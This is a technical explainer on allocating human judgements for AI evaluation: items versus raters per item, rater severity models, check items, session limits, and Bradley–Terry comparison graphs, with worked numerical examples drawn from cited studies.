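A developer who can pay for 1,000 judgements could get one on each of 1,000 items or ten on each of 100. If the aim is to estimate a single average, such as a model's mean helpfulness score, it is usually better to rate more items.

Let σ_b² be the variance between items' true scores and σ_w² the variance among ratings of the same item. With N items, K judgements on each, and independent rating errors, the variance of the overall average is

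σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(NK)

For a fixed budget of B = N × K judgements, the variance of the mean is (Kσ_b² + σ_w²)/B, which grows with K, so one judgement per item is best. Suppose σ_b² is 1 and σ_w² is 2. With 1,000 judgements, the standard error is 0.055 at K = 1 and 0.084 at K = 5. A developer using five judgements per item would need about 2,300 in total to match the precision of 1,000 single ones.

This assumes preparing an item costs nothing. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) makes the same assumption in simulations where 250 judgements are split into either one vote on each of 250 items or five votes on each of 50. But an item may need a prompt written by a virologist or a long run by an AI agent. If preparing an item costs as much as c judgements, the best number of judgements per item, K, is √(cσ_w²/σ_b²). With the variances above and c = 8, K is four.

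When comparing two models, the developer can give both the same prompts, so a hard prompt lowers both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. The relevant variance between items is then σ_d², the variance across prompts in how far one model beats the other. If σ_d² is 0.25 and preparing a prompt with both answers still costs as much as eight judgements, the best K for each answer is √(8 × 2/0.25), or eight. The raters are as noisy as before, but extra prompts are now less useful relative to extra judgements.

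If every judgement costs the same and items cost nothing, one judgement per item (K = 1) is still best for comparing average scores. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* cites a similar result by Dorner and Hardt, who found that under particular assumptions about two-way comparisons, labelling more items can be better than relabelling the same ones if the budget is large enough. But a developer who needs to trust each label, for instance to decide whether to remove a particular answer from a training set, needs enough judgements on every item, however many items there are.

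### When the measure is the spread of opinion

More raters per item can help a great deal when the developer wants a model to match the whole range of human answers. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain reply safe, model A calls it safe 60% of the time, and model B does so 45% of the time. With one human judgement and one verdict from each model, A's verdict has a 48% chance of differing from the human's and B's has a 51% chance, so the two models look almost the same. With hundreds of judgements and verdicts on that reply, A's distribution would be close to the human one and B's would be about 15 percentage points off.

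Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), from Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research, studied this trade-off using simulations in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted a statistical model to existing sets of human ratings, then used it to generate any number of artificial raters and items. Each item received K simulated human judgements and K answers from each of two models, A and B. Model A's answers came from the same distribution as the human judgements, while model B's came from that distribution mixed with random noise. For each budget, from 100 to 50,000 judgements, the researchers looked for the K that best distinguished A from B.

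The results depended mostly on how the models were scored. One score, accuracy, was the share of items on which a model's most common answer matched the most common human answer. Another, total variation, measured the gap between the full distributions of model and human answers. The table gives the smallest budget at which there was a statistically significant difference when B's answers were 30% noise, and the best K at that budget. Dividing the budget by K gives the number of items.

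| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 judgements, K = 1 (2,500 items) | 1,000 judgements, K = 120 (about 8 items) |
| DICES, safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 judgements, K = 1 (1,000 items) | 500 judgements, K = 80 (about 6 items) |
| D3code, offensiveness across 21 countries | 2,500 judgements, K = 2 (1,250 items) | 1,000 judgements, K = 140 (about 7 items) |

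Extra raters didn't help accuracy in these three datasets partly because voting also hid the errors of the weaker model, Model B. When there were enough of its noisy answers, the majority was often right. In one set of simulations with 2,500 judgements in total, the better model had the higher accuracy in 86% of runs at K = 1, 56% at K = 25 and 23% at K = 250. At K = 250 there were only ten items, so many runs probably ended in ties.

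The best number of judgements per item (K) can also depend on whether a developer wants to find out if a new model is better or to publish how much better it is. For total variation on DICES, the strongest evidence of a difference came at K = 80, but the narrowest 95% confidence interval for its size came at K = 7.

Based on these results, Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend using more items to check a model against the majority vote, and more raters to capture the range of opinion. They say that one to five raters are often too few and reliable results often need more than ten, but that around 1,000 judgements can be enough. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reached a similar view for graded scores. They found that five to ten ratings per item are too few for many measures,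 and that collecting as many as 100 could be a better use of a fixed budget. According to *Forest vs Tree*, the habit of collecting three to five ratings per item comes from research on labels for training models, which has different needs.

The advice about ten or more raters is sound for measuring opinion on an item, but the best settings in the simulations leave very few items. Six conversations can't represent all the ways a chatbot might be unsafe. This hardly matters in the simulations, because the noise affects every item in the same way. But a real model might be fine on most topics and fail badly on self-harm, and a six-item test could easily miss that. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only one kind of noise and did not collect new data to check their results. It would be safer to set a minimum number of items for each topic, then use the rest of the budget for extra raters.

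### Habits that follow a rater from item to item

These simulations treated every judgement as coming from a new person. Real raters judge many items and bring the same habits to all of them. If a harsh rater scores every item, adding items does nothing to dilute the harshness. With R raters sharing the work equally, the variance of the overall average becomes

σ_b²/N + σ_r²/R + σ_e²/(NK)

where σ_r² is the variance in raters' overall severity and σ_e² is the variance that remains. Suppose 200 items need five judgements each. If the same five people judge everything, R is 5. If 100 people judge ten items each, R is 100 and the severity term is a twentieth as large, for the same 1,000 judgements. Load limits help here, because a low limit forces the work onto more people.

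When a developer compares two models, differences in how severely raters score matter less if the same people judge both, because a harsh rater marks both down. But for a single average score, the developer wants as many different raters as possible.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much such habits matter. DICES suits this test because all 123 of its raters judged all 350 conversations. The researchers built artificial datasets by randomly drawing conversations and raters from it in two ways. One method drew new raters for each conversation, which broke the link between a person's judgements. The other kept each rater's judgements together.

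Keeping people together made differences between models harder to detect. The best K at 1,000 judgements rose from 40 to 100 for two measures of distribution. One was mean absolute error, the average gap between the model's and the humans' distributions of answers. For accuracy, the best K stayed at 40, but the evidence at 5,000 judgements weakened, with the p-value (the chance of such a result if the models were equal) rising from 0.019 to 0.045.

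The researchers did not test K above 100, so the best value could be higher. With 1,000 judgements in total, 100 raters per item again covers only ten conversations. It is more certain that ignoring raters' habits makes a dataset look more conclusive than it is.

The size of the gap between the models matters at least as much. All those figures are for a weaker model with 30% of its answers replaced at random. With 20% replaced, the number of judgements needed for mean absolute error rose from 1,000 to 2,500, and no number up to 50,000 was enough for accuracy. Developers often compare a model with its slightly improved successor, so a rule of thumb of 1,000 judgements could give them far too few.

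### Noise or real disagreement

The majority-vote calculation assumes that each item has a right answer. Suppose instead that 70% of people find a joke harmless, 30% find it offensive, and nobody is mistaken. A majority of three raters will still label the joke harmless 78% of the time, and a majority of seven 87% of the time, but the extra raters now make it more likely that the label leaves out what 30% of people think.

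Researchers in a tradition that goes back to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene assume that each item has a hidden true label, which raters report with errors. They treat disagreement as noise that the developer should average away. Other researchers argue that disagreement often reflects ambiguous items or people with different values, and that datasets should keep every individual judgement. *Unveiling the Multi-Annotation Process* (2023) says that developers should account for this variation because it affects every stage of building a model. For subjective questions, Homan and colleagues go further and treat the distribution of answers as the truth.

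Which side is right depends on what the raters are asked. If they disagree about whether a piece of code runs, some of them are wrong, but if they disagree about whether a joke is offensive, they may all be reporting their views accurately. Many items involve both fact and opinion. Whether a medical answer is "helpful", for example, depends partly on whether it is correct and partly on how much detail the reader wants.

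A developer can partly separate noise from real differences by asking the same people again later. Someone who changes their mind within days, as often happened in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, is adding noise. Differences that persist when people answer again, or that correlate with country or age, are harder to dismiss as noise. A stable view can still be poorly informed, since people can repeat the same mistake.

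Measuring disagreement takes more raters than finding the majority. If 30% of people hold a view, a random group of five has a 17% chance of including none of them, and a group of ten has a 3% chance. The standard error of the estimated share is √(0.3 × 0.7/K), where K is the number of raters. That is about 20 percentage points with five raters, 10 points with 20 raters and 5 points with 84 raters. Using so many raters is too expensive for most items, so a developer might measure disagreement only on a random sample of sensitive ones.

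Keeping the individual judgements costs almost nothing once the developer has paid for them. NVIDIA's filtering of its preference labels is reasonable for training a reward model on clear cases, but it would be a poor way to find out where people disagree. If a joke offends 30% of people, a developer who keeps the full record can see that disagreement, but still has to decide what the model should do with the joke.

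### Buying more judgements only where raters split

A fixed K assigns as many judgements to obvious items as to hard ones. Adaptive stopping starts with a few judgements and collects more only when the raters disagree. The simplest version asks two people and brings in a third if they split. This gives the same majority as always asking three, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. With raters who are right 70% of the time, both methods are 78.4% accurate, but adaptive stopping needs only 2.42 judgements per item on average.

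Another rule is to keep collecting judgements until one answer is two votes ahead. With the same raters, this gives the right answer 84.5% of the time and takes 3.4 judgements on average. It is slightly more accurate than a fixed panel of five and uses about a third fewer judgements, although a few items will need many more unless the developer sets a maximum.

The savings depend on raters making independent mistakes. When two raters both fall for a persuasive false answer, they agree and the process stops. Under the two-then-three rule, this happens on 9% of items even with independent raters, and more often if they share an employer and its habits. Agreement between the first two raters is stronger evidence that they are right if they come from different labelling companies.

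Adaptive stopping also distorts measures of opinion. Suppose the developer records the share of "safe" votes on each of many replies, and 70% of people would call each reply safe. Under the two-then-three rule, the average recorded share is 72.8%, because items that stop after two agreeing votes are recorded as unanimous. The dataset also overstates how much people agree, since 58% of items are recorded as unanimous, compared with 37% if three people had judged each one.

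Pooling all the votes fixes this when every item has the same split, but not when some items are more divisive than others. If half the replies have 90% support and half have 50%, the true average is 70%. The divisive replies get third votes more often, so they carry more weight and the pooled average is 68.6%. To estimate the spread of opinion, the developer should use only the judgements that every item received, or send a random sample of items to a full panel regardless of how the first raters voted.

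A worse bias arises if someone can decide when to stop after seeing which model is winning. Suppose two models are equally good, and a manager who prefers model A buys judgements on each item one at a time, stopping as soon as A is ahead or after five judgements. A will win on 69% of items, even if no rater has a conflict of interest and every judgement is honest. The developer can prevent this by fixing a stopping rule that treats both models alike before collection begins, and having software apply it.

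### Choosing K from a pilot

*PainterBench* offers a good model for choosing K, although a developer would need to adapt it to the use of the labels:

1. Write down what the labels are for. A correct verdict on each item, a reliable score for each item, an average for one model, a comparison between two and a measure of disagreement can all need different K.
2. Draw at least 30 items at random from the real supply, including the specialist ones, and run the full procedure on them. Use more judgements per item than the final plan is likely to need, take raters from every company involved, and record who gave each judgement. Include some items with known answers.
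3. For scores, estimate single-rater reliability and its lower bound. For verdicts, estimate accuracy and the correlation between errors. Do this separately for each question and each specialism.
4. Solve for K using the cautious figures, and set a maximum. If the maximum is too low to reach the target, clearer instructions or a simpler question may do more good than extra raters.
5. For an average or a comparison, work out whether more items would be a better use of the money. For a complicated measure, simulate the choice by redrawing items and whole raters from the pilot data. Thirty items give only a rough answer, so allow a margin.
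6. Check that enough eligible raters are available within their load limits.
7. Fix K or the stopping rule, collect the judgements, and calculate reliability again on the full data.

Suppose a pilot on Polish items gives a single-rater reliability of 0.40, with a lower bound of 0.30. Reaching 0.75 would take five judgements per item at 0.40 and seven at 0.30. Seven judgements on each of 180 items is 1,260, but the 20 Polish readers in the earlier matching example can supply only 640. The developer could have seven people judge 91 items chosen at random, or have three judge all 180, which would give a reliability of about 0.56 at the lower bound. If the labels will decide what happens to individual answers, 91 more reliable labels are better. If the developer only wants the model's average score in Polish, three judgements on every item will give a more precise estimate and leave 100 judgements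 to spare.

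## Measuring rater quality through shared items and check items

To choose K, a developer needs to know how accurate or severe its raters are. It can estimate this only by comparing raters with each other or with known answers, and the assignment decides which comparisons are possible. Suppose two raters score four answers from 1 to 5, and each answer goes to only one of them:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
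|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2 | 3 | – | – |
| Rater 2 | – | – | 4 | 5 |

Rater 1's average is 2.5 and rater 2's is 4.5. Rater 1 may be two points stricter, or may have received answers that were two points worse. Any mixture of the two would explain the gap equally well. Collecting thousands more scores in the same pattern would not show how much each contributes.

Now suppose rater 2 also scores answer 2 and gives it a 4. Rater 1 gave it a 3, so rater 1 looks one point stricter. On rater 2's scale the four answers would score 3, 4, 4 and 5, so one point of the gap comes from rater 1's severity and the other from the quality of the answers.

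One shared answer is weak evidence, though. If each score has a random error of about 0.7 points, the difference between two people's scores for the same answer has an error of about one point, as large as the gap itself. Averaging the difference over 16 shared answers reduces the error to about 0.25 points.

### Linking raters who rarely meet

Two raters who share no items can still be compared if each shares items with a third rater. Comparisons can also run through a longer chain of raters, but the error grows with each link. If each link has an error of 0.25 points, comparing two raters five links apart has an error of about 0.56 points.

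The alternative is a linking set, a group of items that every rater judges. *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) compared ways to assign raters to exam candidates. Having two raters score every candidate gave the most precise results. When only some candidates could have more than one rater, having all the raters score the same group of candidates worked best.

Large projects have used a similar idea. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) reanalysed a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hate speech. The collection's measurement scale is based on 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 sets of ratings.

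Keeping groups of raters apart can increase the number of judgements needed. Pandita and colleagues used another collection of comments in which the same few people rated each batch of 20. When their simulations kept the batches separate, they needed 2,500 judgements to tell two models apart on accuracy, compared with 500 when they ignored the batches. They also note that public datasets often leave out the identifiers that show which judgements came from the same person. Without these, nobody can correct for a severe rater afterwards.

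Conflict rules can split a pool of raters in the same way. If a developer shows its unreleased model to only one labelling company and sends everything else to another, the two companies' raters share no items. The developer could connect the two groups by having both judge a linking set of published answers from older models, which neither company has a reason to keep secret.

Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for statistical software, suggests ways to join data that have already split into unconnected groups. An analyst can assume that two groups are equal on average, or add invented ratings with very small weights. Both methods replace missing evidence with an assumption. Assuming that two sets of items are equally good is reasonable if a computer divided them at random, but not if one company got the harder work.

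### Estimating accuracy without known answers

When items have right answers that the developer doesn't know, the developer can use the method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for combining several clinicians' records of the same patients. The method estimates the answers, uses them to estimate each rater's error rates, uses those rates to improve the answers, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

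Here is a small case. Raters A, B and C each judge the same 100 replies as safe or unsafe:

| Who disagrees with the other two | Replies |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 45 |
| A | 13 |
| B | 21 |
| C | 21 |

1. Take the majority's answer to each reply as a first guess.
2. Count how often each rater matches it. A does so on 87 replies, and B and C on 79 each. The estimated accuracies are 0.87, 0.79 and 0.79.
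3. Recalculate the answers. On the 13 replies where A stands alone, the odds in favour of B and C are (0.79/0.21)² = 14.2, and the odds in favour of A are 0.87/0.13 = 6.7. The majority is therefore right with probability 14.2/(14.2 + 6.7), or 68%.
4. Re-estimate the accuracies, counting each of those replies as 68% of a success for B and C and 32% of a success for A, and treating the other replies in the same way.

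In the second round, the estimated chance that the majority is right on those 13 replies is 59%, and by the seventh round it is below half. The accuracies settle at 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B and C, which gives A's lone verdict a 62% chance of being right. The first guess overestimated the accuracy of B and C because their own votes helped decide what counted as correct.

With these three raters, the final result is to follow A every time. This is right on 90% of replies, compared with 87% for the majority, so the gain is modest. It would be larger in a pool with many careless raters.

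The example gives each rater a single accuracy. The full method estimates a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can identify a rater who misses unsafe replies but rarely flags safe ones. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when raters seem to have their own systematic biases. The paper also describes an extension called GLAD, which models the chance of a correct label as 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is.

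The key assumption, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), is that raters err independently once the true answer is fixed. If B and C had learned the same wrong rule and always agreed, the method would rate them as perfect and treat every disagreement as A's mistake. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out that the method also assumes each rater behaves the same way throughout. If a rater is careful in the morning and careless by evening, the method assigns a single error rate that is too high for the morning and too low for the evening.

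The calculation does not test whether a right answer exists. *DAiSEE* (2016) used the method to label video clips for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration. For questions like these, the output is a weighted consensus.

### How many judgements random assignment needs

The results of Dawid and Skene's method depend heavily on the first guess. Partly for this reason, Karger, Oh and Shah designed a method for assigning items to raters and combining their answers whose error they could bound mathematically (*Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, 2011). They consider yes-or-no items that are all equally hard.

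Every item gets K raters and every rater gets L items. The assigner writes each item on K slips and each rater on L slips, shuffles both piles and pairs them off. A rater may draw the same item twice, but this is rare in a large project. Random pairing links raters across the whole dataset instead of leaving them in separate groups.

A computer then weights each answer by how reliable its rater appears to be. It estimates that reliability only from the rater's other items, so an answer can't add to its own weight. It alternates between updating its estimates of the correct answers and of the raters' reliability, as Dawid and Skene's method does, but almost any random starting point leads to the same result.

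The number of judgements needed depends on the quality of the crowd,

q = average of (2p − 1)²

where p is a rater's accuracy. A rater who guesses adds 0 and a perfect one adds 1. If everyone is right 70% of the time, q is 0.16. If half the raters are right 90% of the time and half are guessing, the average accuracy is still 70% but q is 0.32, because the method can find the good raters and rely on them.

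To bring the share of wrong answers down to ε, K has to grow in proportion to

(1/q) × log(1/ε)

Cutting errors from 10% to 1% therefore takes about as many extra judgements per item as cutting them from 1% to 0.1%. For majority voting, the first factor is 1/q² in the worst case. If one rater in ten is perfect and the rest guess, 1/q is 10 and 1/q² is 100. When all raters are equally accurate, majority voting does just as well because there are no better raters to favour.

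The formula shows how the number of judgements needed per item grows, but it estimates the actual number poorly. For q = 0.3 and 5% errors, Karger and colleagues prove that at least four judgements per item are necessary in the worst case and that nearly 400 are enough. A developer would therefore need a pilot to choose K.

A more practical result is that weighting the raters beats a majority vote only if

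(K − 1)(L − 1)q² > 1

NVIDIA's dataset averages three judgements per item and 19 items per rater, so (K − 1)(L − 1) is 36. For yes-or-no labels, q would then have to exceed 0.17. Below that, each rater has judged too few items for anyone to learn how good they are. When Karger and colleagues had 28 online workers make 50 colour comparisons, they estimated q at about 0.175. Under the condition, their method should have overtaken majority voting at about five judgements per item, but it did so at about eight.

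They also proved that adaptive assignment, such as sending uncertain items to more raters, can't improve the worst-case growth rate when raters come and go anonymously. It may still save a fixed share of the judgements, as adaptive stopping does. A labelling company that knows its raters can do more, because it can identify the good ones and give them extra work.

### Separating severity from quality

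For scores on a scale, the usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It places the quality of each item and the severity of each rater on one scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to AI outputs. In its basic form,

log(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

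Here θ is the quality of the output, δ is the difficulty of the criterion (factual accuracy may be harder to satisfy than coherence), ρ is the severity of the rater, and τₖ is the difficulty of moving from score k − 1 to score k.

Suppose a summary's quality is 1.5, the criterion's difficulty is 0, and the height of the step from "fair" to "good" is 0.5. For a rater of average severity (ρ = 0), the right side is 1, so when choosing between "fair" and "good", the rater picks "good" 73% of the time. A strict rater with ρ = 1 picks it 50% of the time, and a lenient one with ρ = −1 picks it 88% of the time. The software uses many overlapping scores to estimate the values that fit them best.

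Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also let the steps differ between raters, which reveals raters who avoid both ends of the scale. They used 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected from 15 trained raters, who scored news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI systems. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the summaries written by people. One of the two had received many of its scores from an unusually harsh rater who kept to the middle of the scale.

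This new ranking is tentative. The researchers fitted the model separately for each of the 19 sources because they could not estimate a joint version. If each source's scores are measured against its own group of raters, the 19 scales may not share a zero point, the same problem that arises with two raters who share no items. The researchers present the work as a proof of concept.

The model can also help to select raters. Researchers at Cambridge used 140 English essays, most by learners in Asia, for *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026). Eighty trained raters had each scored every essay overall and on ten aspects of writing.

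The researchers measured each rater's infit, the ratio of how far the rater's scores stray from the model's predictions to how far they should stray by chance alone. A value of 1 means the two are equal. A value well above 1 indicates erratic scoring, and one well below 1 indicates scores that vary too little. The researchers kept only the 12 of 80 raters whose infit was between 0.5 and 1.5 on all 11 measures.

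The other 68 were not necessarily bad raters. Someone with an 84% chance of passing each test would pass all 11 only about 15% of the time if the results were independent. Infit measures consistency with the model, not accuracy. A harsh rater can pass easily because the model allows for severity, and so can a group of raters who share the same mistaken idea of good writing.

Bannò and colleagues then calculated a "fair average" for each essay, the score expected from a selected rater of average severity. A developer could report the same figure for an AI output. But a developer that dropped 85% of its raters would have trouble getting all its items rated, and might lose every rater who reads a rare language. It would often do better to correct scores for rater severity and exclude only raters who are erratic on many items.

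### How far skilled raters agree

Even experienced raters often disagree. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines a forecasting tournament in which participants rated the usefulness of each other's written reasoning from 1 to 5. Among 850 pairs of raters who had rated at least 100 of the same explanations, the average kappa was 0.24.

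| Material | Raters | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters' reasoning | Experienced forecasters | Kappa | 0.24 |
| News summaries, four criteria | 15 trained raters | Weighted kappa | 0.31 to 0.50 |
| Learners' essays, overall score | 80 trained raters | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.30 |
| The same essays | The 12 selected raters | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.58 |
| NVIDIA's chatbot comparisons | Raters recruited by two companies | Weighted kappa | 0.89 |

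Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale as kappa, but the two measures treat ratings that are close but not identical differently, so small differences between rows mean little. The Cambridge group removed inconsistent people and NVIDIA filtered out disagreement, which raised the last two figures.

Kappa also depends on how often raters use each score. If two raters each call 90% of replies safe, they will agree on 82% by chance, so actual agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. If each had called half the replies safe, the same 90% agreement would give 0.80. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute their low figures to this effect, because most of their raters gave the top score very often. On factual accuracy, two raters gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time.

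Making the scale coarser doesn't necessarily help. When Karvetski and colleagues reduced their five scores to two, raters agreed on 68.6% of explanations, but the average kappa fell to 0.12.

Two raters can have low agreement just because one is stricter. If one rater scores three answers 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, they never agree exactly but rank the answers identically. Correcting for severity would remove this disagreement, but not disagreement caused by carelessness, unclear instructions or different tastes.

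Ratings can be useful even when agreement between raters is low. In one study, raters judged forecasters' explanations, and the forecasts could later be checked against events. The average rating of an explanation had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of that forecast, but luck plays a large part in any single forecast. When ratings were averaged over at least ten explanations by the same person, their correlation with that person's accuracy was 0.40. In a second study, which used different forecasters and asked raters a simpler question about helpfulness, the correlation for single forecasts was 0.19.

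High agreement can be just as misleading, because raters may share a bias. The forecasters' ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of an explanation's length, though length was almost unrelated to accuracy. Sachdeva and Boudol found another hidden fault when nine language models rated comments for hate speech. The models agreed well on whether a comment called for violence, with an alpha of 0.76, but the steps of the five-point scale were out of order. Moving up to a higher score could therefore require less violence than moving up to a lower one.

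### What check items can and can't measure

Check items give a more direct test, but it takes a surprising number of them to judge one person. Suppose good raters are right 90% of the time, weak ones are right 70% of the time, and the developer dismisses anyone below a pass mark:

| Check items | Pass mark | Good raters dismissed | Weak raters kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 4% | 24% |
| 40 | 33 | 4% | 6% |

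In a large pool, even a small error rate means dismissing many good raters. If 900 of 1,000 raters are good, about 39 good raters and 76 weak ones will fail the 20-item test, so about a third of those dismissed would be good raters. Before dismissing raters who fail, the developer could give them a second test.

If one item in ten is a check, a rater reaches 20 checks only after 200 items. At 19 to 32 items per person, as in NVIDIA's dataset, each rater would see two or three checks. Those may expose someone answering at random, but they are too few to rank the other raters. A project with many short-term raters has to rely more on ordinary shared items, using Dawid and Skene's method or the Rasch model, and save check items for estimating the accuracy of the whole pool and the correlation between raters' errors.

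Testing raters at the start is cheaper, but Karger and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee effort afterwards. On an open platform, a rater who fails can also return under a new account.

Check items become known as raters see them. If a developer has 200 and shows each rater a random 20, ten raters who compare notes will have seen about 130 between them. Raters may also recognise check items because they are easier than the real work, are written in an older model's style, or appear twice. Once raters know which items are checks, good scores on them no longer show how carefully they do the rest.

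A developer can limit this by drawing check items from the same supply as ordinary ones, retiring them after a set number of uses, and adding new ones regularly. If accuracy rises on old check items but not on new ones, the old ones have probably leaked. The new ones need reliable answers, which may take a panel of experts. Some items don't need a panel, as in the forecasting tournament, where the answer is known once the outcome of the predicted event is.

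Developers also tend to choose check items with clear answers, so raters may do worse on the rest of their work than on the checks. A rater who passes every simple arithmetic check could still believe a persuasive false claim about medicine.

A developer could check preference labels against its own staff's choices, but this would measure whether raters share the staff's taste. OpenAI wanted that in 2022, but it would defeat a project meant to collect a range of opinions. Such a project can include pairs in which one answer is blank or ignores the question. These pairs catch inattention but can't show whether someone judges two good answers thoughtfully.

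A developer that repeats items to test whether a rater is consistent should compare the result with other people's consistency on the same items, rather than expect perfection.

### Using measured decline to set a load limit

Rater quality is easier to measure when each rater judges more items, but this conflicts with the case for keeping workloads low. With K = 3 and q = 0.16, the condition for beating a majority vote requires at least 21 items per rater. Karger and colleagues add that capping each person's work means recruiting more people and waiting longer. A developer can avoid much of the conflict by limiting session length and letting raters return on other days.

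Time pressure may matter as much as the number of items. In 2025, people who rate answers for Google's AI told the Guardian that their deadlines had become tighter, and some worried about the quality of their work. These interviews can't show how much accuracy fell, but they suggest that a load limit should come with a minimum time per item, since a rater rushing to meet a daily quota may skip fact-checking.

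Raising pay may not solve this. Karger and colleagues cite experiments by Mason and Watts in which higher pay brought faster responses but not better ones, though they caution that the long-term effects are unclear.

Some items take far longer to rate than others. The professional tasks in GDPval took experts about seven hours each on average to complete, and each comparison of the finished pieces took more than an hour. An expert could therefore make at most seven comparisons in an eight-hour day, while a rater who spends four minutes on each pair of chatbot answers could read 120. If both had a limit of 32 items a day, the expert could not reach it, and the chatbot rater would reach it in just over two hours.

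The assigner can set the limit in time instead. If item j takes tⱼ minutes and rater i has Tᵢ minutes, the load condition becomes

Σⱼ tⱼxᵢⱼ ≤ Tᵢ

This breaks the whole-number property when items differ in length. For example, a rater with 90 minutes available and two one-hour comparisons to do would get one and a half of them. Grouping short items into batches about as long as one large item restores the property.

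To find out when accuracy falls, the developer can place check items at random points in each session. Random placement matters because otherwise the later items might simply be harder. Suppose the results, pooled across raters, are:

| Hour | Accuracy | Value of a judgement, compared with the first hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 100% |
| 2 | 85% | 95% |
| 3 | 84% | 89% |
| 4 | 80% | 69% |
| 5 | 74% | 44% |

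The last column uses (2p − 1)², the measure of rater quality from random assignment. Accuracy falls by only 12 points over the session, but a judgement in the fifth hour is worth less than half of one in the first. If bringing in a fresh rater costs one and a half times as much per judgement as keeping the current one, the fresh rater is better value once the current rater's judgements fall below two-thirds of their first-hour value. The developer should therefore end sessions after four hours.

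To measure the drop from 84% to 80% with a standard error of two points, the developer needs about 740 check answers in each of those hours, so it would have to pool raters and set one limit for similar work. It should also compare the same people early and late, because those who tire fastest may leave before the fifth hour, which would make the drop look smaller than it is.

For subjective scores, the developer can instead check whether each rater's severity changes during a session. If linking items appear in random order, the developer can estimate severity separately for the early and late parts of the session. A rater who becomes harsher may still rank answers well, so the developer could correct the scores without shortening the session. If the scores also become erratic, a shorter session is the better remedy.

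Limits on raters' exposure to disturbing material should follow medical advice and the raters' own reports rather than their accuracy, because a rater may go on judging the material correctly while their health suffers. Raters should also be free to stop. A higher K, meaning more judgements per item, exposes more people to each item. At four minutes per judgement, a thousand harmful items take 200 hours with three judgements each and 333 hours with five. If each rater may spend at most an hour a day on them for 20 days, the developer needs 10 raters for three judgements per item and 17 for five.

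## Allocating comparisons for preference labels

When raters score single outputs, the developer decides only who judges which output. For preference labels, the developer also chooses which two outputs to show together. Seven models answering the same prompt produce 21 possible pairs, and 30 models produce 435, so raters can usually judge only a small share of them.

Conflict rules also exclude raters from a larger share of the work when the items are pairs. With four models, a rater barred from judging one loses three of the six pairs, and a rater barred from judging two loses five.

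### What one comparison reveals

Most developers turn preferences into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. Each model or output i has a strength score uᵢ, and

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

If two scores are equal, each side has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 gives the stronger side a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them. The developer looks for the scores that make the observed results most probable.

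Suppose raters compare two models m times, and the first wins with probability p. The share of wins has a variance of p(1 − p)/m. The score difference is log(p/(1 − p)), which changes 1/(p(1 − p)) times as fast as p does. Multiplying the variance by the square of that rate gives

variance of the score difference ≈ 1/(m × p(1 − p))

Each comparison therefore adds p(1 − p) to the developer's information about the difference. This amount is largest when the two sides are evenly matched.

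| Chance that the stronger side wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 119 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives the example of a chess champion playing a beginner. Everyone knows who will win, so we learn little from the game about how good either player is.

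### How the comparison graph sets precision

With more than two models, a developer can also learn about a pair indirectly. If raters compare A with B and B with C, the results give some evidence about how A compares with C. The comparison graph has a point for each model and a line between each pair that raters have compared.

Han and colleagues treat this graph as an electrical circuit. Each line is a resistor whose resistance, 1/(m × p(1 − p)), is the variance that its comparisons would give on their own. The variance of the score difference between any two models is approximately the resistance of the whole circuit between them. Resistances in a row add up, as independent errors do along a chain of comparisons. Parallel routes lower the resistance because each gives separate evidence about the same difference.

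Suppose there are four equally strong models, A, B, C and D, and 600 comparisons to allocate. In a chain design, raters compare A with B, B with C and C with D, 200 times each. Each link has a resistance of 1/(200 × 0.25) = 0.02, so the variance of the estimated difference in strength between A and D is 3 × 0.02 = 0.06.

If raters instead compare all six pairs 100 times each, every link has a resistance of 1/(100 × 0.25) = 0.04. B and C are at the same voltage, so the link between them carries no current. That leaves three routes from A to D: the direct link at 0.04, and the routes through B and through C at 0.08 each. Adding the reciprocals gives 25 + 12.5 + 12.5 = 50, so the variance is 1/50 = 0.02. The chain would need 1,800 comparisons to reach the same variance.

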